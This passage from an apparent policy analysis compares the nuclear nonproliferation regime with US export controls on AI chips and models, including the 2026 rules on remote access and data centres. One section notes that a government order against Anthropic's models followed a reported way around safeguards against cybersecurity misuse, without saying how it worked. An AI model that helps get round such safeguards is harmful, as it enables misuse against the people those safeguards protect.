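The state with z of 6 joined for a payment of 3. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty s has to be at least 4/0.5 − 3 = 5. If they catch one in ten, it has to be at least 4/0.1 − 3 = 37. The penalty s also has to rise if the founders raise the other penalty, d, to reduce the payment. Raising d from 1 to 2 lets them cut this state's payment from 3 to 2, but a cheat then has less to forfeit, so s has to rise from 5 to 6 if inspectors catch half of all cheats.

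In Verdier's model, founders use all three incentives together only if a unit of reward costs them exactly as much as a unit of both threats combined. Verdier admits that this condition is very restrictive, and suggests that it reflects an unsettled debate about whether rewards or threats are more efficient. He also treats the founders as one player, although they were two hostile superpowers and Britain. The hegemonic and structural explanations would account differently for the agreement among these three states.

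### Sweden, South Korea and the states that stayed out

Verdier cites Sweden as an example of a country for which the treaty was enough. Sweden was neutral and kept a weapons programme until 1972. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but did not want to, and that the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Norway, which had NATO's protection, had already ruled out nuclear weapons.

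Erlander's condition fits Verdier's model poorly. In the model, a state needs the same inducement to join whether or not its rival joins, because arming is worth z − c either way. But Sweden seems to have cared a great deal about what West Germany did. The treaty may have persuaded Sweden mainly by making a German bomb less likely, rather than by offering it an inducement to abstain.

South Korea took more persuading. In the 1970s it announced it would buy a French reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Washington threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor South Korea was building, promised to keep American troops in the country, and blocked the purchase. Something similar happened in Taiwan in 1975–76. The bilateral alliances that had given Washington leverage over Rhee and Chiang now gave it leverage over their successors' nuclear plans. After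 the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also joined the treaty, with American mediation and money.

Israel, India and Pakistan never signed the treaty, and North Korea signed but later renounced it. India said it would join only if the nuclear powers disarmed. Verdier argues that they could not have disarmed without weakening the guarantees that kept other states from arming, so bringing in India might have lost the treaty several other members.

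Verdier is less convincing on punishment. By his own account, the Carter administration exempted India from sanctions and the Reagan administration kept up full military aid to Pakistan until 1990. Washington also made side deals with states outside the treaty. Research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, which several scholars discuss in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), found that when American officials failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, they got each government to agree not to test or declare them. Verdier's model cannot represent such a deal because it only allows a state to disarm or not. A founder with more options might seek partial restraint from a state that would demand too much in return for disarming.

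### What the membership data show

Verdier tested the model on the dates when states ratified the NPT. His data run to 2002 and cover all sovereign states except the five recognised nuclear powers. His main results are based on 157 countries, 151 of which ratified. He used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the chance that a country that has not yet ratified will do so in a given year.

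He measured z by a country's history of conflict with its neighbours, including whether it had an "enduring rivalry", meaning at least six militarised disputes over twenty years. He used wealth and population to estimate how easily the country could afford a weapons programme, and guarantees and aid from a superpower to represent the side deals.

| Factor | Change in the chance of ratifying |
|---|---|
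| Enduring rivalry | −41% |
| Defence guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact | −57% |
| GDP per head, one standard deviation above the mean | −35% |
| Population, one standard deviation above the mean | −23% |
| US aid per head, one standard deviation above the mean | +4% |
| Years 1991–2002 | +131% |

Most of these figures match the model's predictions. Countries that had rivals or could more easily afford the bomb were slower to join, while protected countries were quicker. The number of states that had already joined had no clear effect, which counts against the idea that governments ratified to conform.

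However, the results depend on which variables Verdier included. In his first version, neither rivalry nor guarantees had a statistically significant effect. They became significant after he added a separate variable for members of the Rio Pact, the 1947 defence treaty with Latin America, who were slow to ratify the NPT. He has no real explanation for this exception. Latin American governments may have seen less need for the NPT because they had signed their own treaty in 1967 to keep the region free of nuclear weapons. US aid had the predicted effect only when he dropped the variable for democracy.

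The guarantees are also a poor measure of side deals. Many came through NATO, but Verdier counts them as bilateral because his model has no regional level. Most American guarantees also predate the NPT by more than a decade, so Washington did not offer them in exchange for signatures. They may still have made signing more attractive, but the data cannot show that the founders tailored them to each state's compliance costs. Ratification also did not guarantee restraint, since Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all ratified and then cheated. The data do not measure negotiating costs either, and Verdier acknowledges that testing their effect would take a sample of several regimes.

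He also compared periods. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would not sell. Its members soon disagreed. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build enrichment and reprocessing plants for foreign customers. The group did not meet for thirteen years. From 1977 to 1991, states ratified the treaty at about half the rate of the years before and after. In 1992, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden, France and Germany began cooperating again and the suppliers tightened their rules.

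Verdier takes this as support for his theory, but the theory implies that when punishing outsiders becomes harder, the founders should offer better terms so that fewer outsiders remain to punish. He derives a fall in membership by assuming that the founders left their offers unchanged, which does seem to be what happened. The episode is decent evidence that control over supply mattered. It is also evidence that the founders were less calculating in managing the regime than his model assumes.

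### Other regimes

Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* extends the argument beyond nuclear weapons. It calls the overpayment created by a uniform offer the "member surplus". This surplus is large when compliance costs differ widely between states and each state's behaviour does a lot of harm to others, because founders then want many members and have to pay some of them heavily. High negotiating costs favour a multilateral agreement, while a high member surplus favours bilateral ones. When both are high, founders should combine both kinds of agreement and exclude more states. The theory makes no prediction when both are low.

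They apply this to four cases. Foreign investment agreements have a high surplus, and standard drafts make them easy to negotiate. States have signed more than 2,700 bilateral investment treaties but no general one. Human rights agreements are hard to negotiate, and governments lose little from abuses in other countries and give up little to prevent them, so the treaties are broad and shallow. Trade and climate agreements have a high surplus but are also hard to negotiate. Trade rules combine a general agreement with many separate deals, while the climate treaties gave different members different obligations, and only 38 countries accepted binding targets.

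The cases fit, but Thompson and Verdier assigned the high and low values themselves, already knowing how each regime had turned out. They also overstate the savings from multilateralism. They point out that 100 countries would need 4,950 agreements to link every pair, but a founder such as the United States would need only 99 if all it wanted was a promise from each of the others, and a large foreign ministry could manage that many.

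Their point about information is more useful. Tailored deals save money only when the founder knows how much compliance would cost each state. Otherwise, every state will claim the highest cost. In the earlier example, all three would ask for 7, so separate deals would cost 21 plus three negotiations, while a treaty would cost 21 plus one negotiation.

Thompson and Verdier also reply to the view that powerful states choose whichever form gives them the most leverage. They argue that such states would then always divide their partners and bargain with them one at a time, which they do not. This refutes a crude hegemonic explanation, but it is less effective against the version in which a dominant state chooses the form that meets its needs, since it may need many members more than it needs leverage over each one. The efficiency argument is also compatible with either explanation, because it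 assumes founders who already share a goal and can pay for it.

The main lesson for the AI cases is that a bilateral deal may supplement an existing treaty for a partner that finds compliance burdensome, so the deal alone does not show that a dominant state rejected a multilateral agreement. To tell whether a deal is a supplement or a rejection, we have to check whether a general agreement exists and whether the deal makes the partner more likely to join it.

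### Whether superpower collusion was hegemonic or structural

Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) addresses the agreement between the founders, which Verdier leaves out. Some scholars see the NPT as a grand bargain in which most states willingly gave up weapons so that others would too. Others see it as a cartel that the nuclear powers imposed. Coe and Vaynman argue that the two views have to be combined. A few states would have armed regardless, so the superpowers had to coerce them, which was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily.

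Coercion also required both superpowers. If the United States had cut off a state that wanted the bomb, the Soviet Union could have gained a client state by helping it, and vice versa. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other states. They find it in the negotiation of the treaty, in joint pressure on hesitant governments to join, and in each side's refusal to help states the other was trying to stop.

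The NPT is hard to describe as hegemony, since neither superpower could have set the terms alone. It fits the structural explanation well, and relative gains help explain why two rivals could agree. The treaty preserved both superpowers' lead over other states and did little to change the balance between them. In Grieco's formula, a deal that gives each side 10 leaves no gap in gains, so it is worth 10 to each however much they fear each other.

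The timing is more disputed. In the 1950s each superpower saw advantages in letting selected allies have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman think both changed their minds after France and China acquired the bomb and became more troublesome allies. If so, the treaty was a way to restrain partners. This is one of the two containment needs in the hegemonic explanation, but here two dominant states had that need at once.

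Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the article for Maddux and Macdonald's forum, doubts that trouble with allies was decisive and points instead to the growth of the Soviet arsenal. While the United States was safe from a Soviet strike, it could safely share nuclear weapons with its allies in Europe. Once it was vulnerable, any ally able to fire them could drag it into a catastrophe. Moscow worried most about West Germany. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was aimed at West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974.

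Nuti's account is structural, but it depends on how evenly matched the great powers were, not only on how many there were. There were two throughout the Cold War, both when they shared weapons with allies and when they colluded to stop the spread, but the balance between them changed. Parity does not explain all of their cooperation, since the superpowers had already worked together to set up the IAEA between 1953 and 1957, as Elisabeth Roehrlich notes in the same forum.

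Francis Gavin's *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) is closer to the hegemonic explanation. Gavin argues that the United States has worked since 1945 to keep nuclear weapons from both friends and enemies, and that this was a separate goal of its grand strategy, alongside containing communism and opening markets. It used treaties, threats and security guarantees, more in its own interest than to provide a public good. On this view, the NPT and the side deals served the same goal.

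Gavin's argument explains the pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, in which the Soviet Union had no part, but it is very broad. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the forum, notes that his list of inhibition policies includes civilian nuclear cooperation and stationing nuclear weapons on allied territory, and wonders what it leaves out. If both sharing and withholding nuclear technology count as evidence of the same need to inhibit proliferation, that need doesn't predict what form an agreement will take. American priorities also shifted. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan Washington would set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme for the time being.

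The end of the Cold War should have helped to separate the two explanations. According to *A subtle call to greatness*, the American delegation at a 1995 conference won an indefinite extension of the NPT against the wishes of many other governments. The two superpowers together had failed to achieve this during the Cold War. The extension looks like a result of American dominance, but the treaty also outlived the two-power system in which it began, keeping its basic terms and gaining members. *Durable institution under fire* argues that the regime did well with two great powers and with one, and may do worse with several. If so, the number of great powers does not explain the treaty's form between 1968 and the 2000s, though it may explain how well the founders enforce it.

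Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that nuclear weapons spread more slowly when suppliers act as a cartel, which is harder to hold together when several great powers compete. Her argument only partly fits the supplier disputes of the late 1970s, because France and West Germany were American allies competing for business. More recent work reports that the regime's foundations are weakening. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) attribute this to a less favourable balance of power, but also to polarisation inside the United States and a loss of American legitimacy. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, from January 2026, argues that competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation the regime relied on.

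Overall, the structural explanation accounts better for the treaty, and the hegemonic one accounts better for the side deals. The United States could not have closed the market for nuclear weapons in 1968 without the Soviet Union, but it could decide alone what to offer South Korea or Pakistan. Its offers varied with what it needed from each country at the time.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

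The founders of the NPT offered other countries benefits for not acquiring nuclear weapons, while keeping their own. They promised to disarm, but the United States and the Soviet Union never did. In AI, the United States and China worry mostly about each other, so an agreement on frontier models would have to restrict its own founders, a case Verdier's model does not cover. The nuclear precedent would fit better if Washington and Beijing agreed to keep some AI capability from everyone else. They would first have to decide that its spread threatened them both more than it helped either one.

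Most AI developers are also private companies. A government that accepts a payment for restraint may not control the laboratories that must show it, and companies in the founding states may want to sell to the countries those states are trying to punish. This is a difference of degree, since the nuclear supplier group broke down over exports too. But nuclear plants had few buyers, and governments licensed nearly every sale, while AI companies sell access to their models to millions of customers, often over the internet.

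A deeper problem is that civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. The NPT could reward members with reactors and fuel because the most dangerous steps, enriching uranium to weapons grade and separating plutonium, are at least partly distinct from generating electricity. The distinction was never clean, and India made its 1974 device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In AI, the chips that a hospital system uses can also train a model for cyberattacks, so a founder that rewards members with chips is handing over part of what it wants to limit. Even a country with no military rival nearby could lose a good deal of economic growth by giving up frontier AI. More states would then lose a lot by complying, and Verdier's founders would rely less on a treaty alone and more on side deals and exclusion.

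The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and inspectors can weigh it. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent measure for AI. They could count chips, measure the computation used to train a model, or test what the finished model can do. But better training methods can produce the same capability from fewer chips, and copying a finished model takes only a storage device. Verification is hardest between the United States and China, but it is a problem for any agreement whose members have reason to cheat. In the worked example, cutting the chance of catching a cheat from one in two to one in ten raised the necessary penalty from 5 to 37. Founders would struggle to make a threat of that size believable, especially against a country that buys their chips or supplies the materials to make them.

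## American export controls on AI chips and models

Companies that want the most advanced AI chips have had no other source if the United States refuses them, whereas in the 1970s a government that wanted a nuclear reprocessing plant could turn to France. Since October 2022 Washington has used this lack of alternatives to restrict chip sales through its own regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the regulations and decides on applications for export licences. It can judge each application on its merits or start from a presumption of denial, which in practice usually amounts to a ban.

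These rules are unilateral, but they only work if nobody else sells what Washington withholds.

### How one state can control chips made abroad

The 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, gives the standard account of this kind of power. Banks, internet companies and manufacturers tend to connect through a few hubs, because a hub becomes more useful as more of them join it. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Under American pressure, for example, the European Union made SWIFT, a Belgian bank-messaging company, disconnect Iranian banks in 2012.

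Even a large state has this power only if the hub falls under its jurisdiction and it has the laws and agencies to give orders to the companies that run the hub.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. American law applies to TSMC through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools. A chip designed by a Chinese company and made in Taiwan may therefore need an American licence, even if it never enters the United States.

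Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and a country that cannot perform one essential step cannot finish the chip. A state can act alone if every supplier of some essential step is subject to its law. If even one capable supplier is free to sell, a ban mostly moves the business to that supplier. In 2022, the United States could act alone on AI chips, but only partly on the machines that make them.

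### The rules of 2022 to 2024

The rule of 7 October 2022 restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and some of the equipment for making semiconductors, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. The hegemonic explanation requires evidence like this speech, in which an official stated a specific aim before the rule appeared.

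BIS's 2022 rule restricted advanced chips, defined as those that scored at least 4,800 on a measure later called total processing performance (TPP) and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Soon after the rule, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a slower link.

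| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Under the 2022 test | Under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule a year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS replaced the link speed criterion with performance density, which is processing power relative to chip size. This change brought the A800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose processing power score of 2,368 was below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would be controlled.

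Chinese buyers had also been getting chips through other countries. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) records that BIS responded by extending licence requirements to countries such as Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates within a year of imposing the original controls on China.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* again tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also extended controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside the processor. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* treats this addition as an attempt to close a potential loophole.

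### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the most ambitious of these measures, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy the chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries were in the middle tier.

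Each middle-tier country had a quota for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100 chips at 15,832 TPP each, shared among buyers without a special authorisation from BIS. A data centre company could apply for a national authorisation, with a separate and much larger limit. Large cloud companies from the United States and its closest allies could apply for a general authorisation, which let them build in many countries without using up those countries' quotas, but they could place no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of the most powerful models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wants to copy the model needs them.

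The rule was unilateral, but it applied the same general principles to every country within a tier, which Ruggie associated with multilateral arrangements. The rule also gave most governments a reason to ask Washington for better terms. Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were in the middle tier with Switzerland, Israel and Singapore.

In comments to BIS, the American chip industry's trade association objected that the quota system covered many mainstream products and older chips, regardless of their intended use, and would weaken American leadership (SIA, 2025).

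The Trump administration seemed to agree. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue another. That week Trump was visiting the Middle East, where American companies wanted to expand. The official reasons were that the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged American diplomatic relations, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). By July officials were debating whether to replace it at all, according to two industry sources cited in Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025).

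BIS kept the older controls on China. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that the agency also warned suppliers that a Chinese company unable to buy a restricted chip could still rent one in a foreign data centre. BIS called training AI models for Chinese companies this way a red flag, which meant that suppliers should be careful but did not need a licence in every case.

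### Selling to China for a share of the revenue

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, when the administration began requiring one. In July the administration promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, and in December Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same processing power, so its total processing performance (TPP) is more than six times the H20's.

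It was unclear how the government could lawfully collect its share, because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. In January 2026 Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. BIS required chips bound for China to be tested in the United States first, so chips from Taiwan would enter as imports and be subject to the tariff.

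The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register text, exports must not reduce supply to American customers, buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States.

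That last condition limits relative gains by protecting the absolute American lead, though the ratio can still fall. Suppose American customers added 10 units of computing power to the 75 in Segal's figures, and Chinese customers added the maximum of 5 to their 15. The American lead would grow from 60 units to 65, but the ratio would fall from 5:1 to 4.25:1. American customers can also buy newer chips that China cannot, so the real ratio would favour the United States more than in this example.

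Officials gave a strategic reason for selling chips to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology, but not the best American chips. Sullivan had wanted to keep China behind by withholding chips. If the need to hold back a rival can justify both policies, it does not predict which one a government will choose.

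Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it, which suggests that Beijing also worried about how a mutually profitable trade would affect its position. If the structural explanation is right, both states should have this worry.

### What the Netherlands and Japan controlled

American companies make many of the machines in a chip factory, but the Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon make other essential machines. Washington had been pressing the Dutch since Trump's first term. In 2019 the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China lapse, and ASML has never delivered one there. It continued to sell China older immersion lithography machines, which can also make fairly advanced chips if the manufacturer prints each layer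 in several passes.

The October 2022 rule stopped American makers of chipmaking tools from supplying China's most advanced chip factories and barred American citizens from helping those factories. This put American companies at a disadvantage while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still sell. Biden met the prime ministers of Japan and the Netherlands in Washington in January 2023, and officials of the three governments reached an understanding later that month.

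The United States, the Netherlands and Japan did not publish their agreement on chipmaking equipment. In March the Dutch trade minister wrote to parliament that the Netherlands would require licences to export some lithography machines on national security grounds. The letter did not mention China. Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its export control list and said it was not aiming at any particular country. Its rules took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. In October the United States added equipment controls that Mondaq's *Higher Fences* describes as an apparent attempt to match the Dutch and Japanese ones.

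Washington could back its request with a threat, because ASML's machines contain American parts and BIS could have claimed authority over them under the same kind of rule it used for TSMC. This would have been risky, since ASML could have tried to design out the American parts, and the United States needed its cooperation on much else. An agreement also let Washington rely on Dutch and Japanese officials to enforce the controls, which an American order would not have done.

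The governments have not fully explained why they avoided a treaty. Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, said only that the matter was too sensitive to say much about. A public agreement against China would have invited retaliation, and China provided more than a quarter of ASML's revenue in 2023. Each government could restrict exports under existing national law, whereas a treaty would have needed parliamentary approval. The obvious multilateral forum was the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate export controls, but it works by consensus and Russia, as a member, could block new controls there.

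The United States, the Netherlands and Japan in effect formed a small club of suppliers, though each government issued its own national rule. The hegemonic explanation predicts such a club when a few other states control part of the supply. Washington indirectly acknowledged the bargain in its December 2024 rule, which claimed authority over more foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted equipment from about thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. Equipment from South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore was not exempt.

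Allied export controls still do not fully match American ones. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that one proposal before the Senate in November 2026 would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

### Chinese minerals

China controls a bottleneck of its own in rare earths. It also produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which some semiconductors require. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rule, China announced that it would require licences for gallium and germanium exports from 1 August. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced its new equipment controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

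These steps were a nuisance, but the rare-earth controls of 2025 were more serious because carmakers and arms manufacturers depend on magnets that contain rare earths. China began licensing seven of the metals in April 2025, in response to American tariffs, and some foreign factories soon ran short. On 9 October it announced a much broader system. A product made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of its value, and Beijing would review sales for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses case by case. The rule for foreign-made products worked much like the American rule for foreign chips made with American tools.

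Ten days before China announced its new controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had begun applying its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of. This Affiliates Rule would have covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended its controls, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, unless it extends the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The two governments later extended their wider trade truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

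American officials had previously presented export controls as a matter of national security and therefore not open to trade, but now they had traded one. The pressure may have continued after the meeting. Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* reports that by November 2026 the United States had added nobody to its main blacklist, the Entity List, for over a year, the longest such gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June that the administration was holding off on listing the AI company DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than a hundred others that it had identified as security risks.

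China's leverage has limits too. An economist in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* thought that reimposing the rare-earth controls would wreck the truce China wanted to keep. Each use of the threat also gives other countries more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. Rare earths are not especially scarce, and China's advantage comes mainly from refining capacity, which others could eventually build.

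### Access to Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026 the government applied export controls to a finished AI model. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had just released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available to a smaller group. On 12 June Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies the legal basis as a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies.

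The order covered citizens of allied countries as well as Chinese citizens, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that complying would require it to disable both models for all its customers. The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks, but the company considered the flaw too narrow to justify withdrawing a product with so many users.

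On 26 June, Commerce eased some restrictions on Mythos 5, letting selected American companies and agencies use it. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic promised to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for later models. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Neither Anthropic nor the government described the technical changes, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). In the same weeks, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

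National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order behind the suspension the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The United States can have complete authority over a model when a single American company runs it. Washington needed no help from Dutch or Taiwanese firms, and the order took effect within hours. But the case is weak evidence about containment, because the stated concern was a flaw in a product, the order did not distinguish between rivals and partners, and American customers also lost access. Critics also complained that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up, and a model stops being a bottleneck once someone else offers a close substitute.

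### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, eighteen months after it stopped enforcing that rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main provisions, which took effect on 19 November. The new rule formally abolishes the three tiers and the control on model weights, but the law that Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on remains in force.

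Its central provision deals with rented computing power. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives the limit as about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent if each newer chip has a TPP of about 36,000. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt.

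A supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre will not answer, the supplier has to assume the worst. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the rule uses a chokepoint to build a panopticon, because a foreign data centre that wants American chips has to reveal its customers.

The second main provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption fits the aim of stopping diversion, because Washington can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over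 local competitors in five growing markets. We cannot determine from the text of the rule alone how much each of these considerations mattered.

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary can add more countries. BIS also said it might respond with import restrictions if governments tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

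Singapore responded by seeking its own terms. Its ministries said in a statement that they were discussing with American officials "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks in Singapore. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* gives Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue as 22 per cent, but only 1 per cent of the chips stay there, so Singapore had less to lose than its revenue share implies. Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply. A unilateral rule can thus start a bilateral negotiation in which the weaker government asks for the deal.

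### Needs and dependence

The chip controls fit the hegemonic explanation fairly well. Washington had stated its aim in advance, controlled the supply of the best chips, and acted alone. Where it did not control the supply, it formed a small group with those who did. The prediction that a bilateral deal is the best way to restrain a partner needs amending, because Washington restrained Singapore and Malaysia with the same kind of unilateral rule it used against China. A state that controls a bottleneck seems able to restrain partners without a deal, at least at first.

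Comparing similar partners also favours the dominant-state explanation. South Korea has a larger economy than the Netherlands and is also an American ally, but in December 2024 only the Netherlands, which already had its own equipment controls, got the exemption. In November 2026 BIS chose case-by-case review for Malaysia and a presumption of approval for the United Arab Emirates, which had negotiated separately with Washington. Neither Malaysia nor the Emirates is strong enough to threaten the United States, so threat cannot explain the difference in their treatment. All four countries were subject to unilateral American rules that differed only in their terms. American needs affected the terms of the Asian alliances more clearly than their form, and the same seems true here.

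China's rare-earth rules are the best evidence for the structural explanation. China also controls a bottleneck, and it did almost exactly what Washington had done, even claiming authority over goods made in third countries. American needs cannot explain China's behavior. The hegemonic explanation does allow for a second strong state with its own needs, but the more it relies on this allowance, the closer it comes to the claim that any state will act alone when it can.

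The concessions Washington had to make are also structural, though not in Waltz's sense. The Netherlands hardly matters in his count of great powers, but it matters here because one Dutch company makes a lithography machine that nobody else can make. Farrell and Newman's account explains this better than either of the main explanations because it focuses on who controls which part of a network. However, it can make any country with an indispensable company look powerful in hindsight, and Washington still got most of what it asked for despite Dutch control over lithography.

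The controls of 2022 and 2023 outlived Biden's presidency but the Diffusion Rule did not, although the distribution of computing power stayed much the same. The United States acted unilaterally under both Biden and Trump, but the volume and terms of its sales to China changed.

### The dispute between Treasury and Commerce

In 2026 members of Trump's cabinet disagreed openly about how to enforce the controls. The immediate subject was Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that had reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. American officials suspected it of diverting some of them to China. Megaspeed had said there was no evidence of this, and the Justice Department was investigating.

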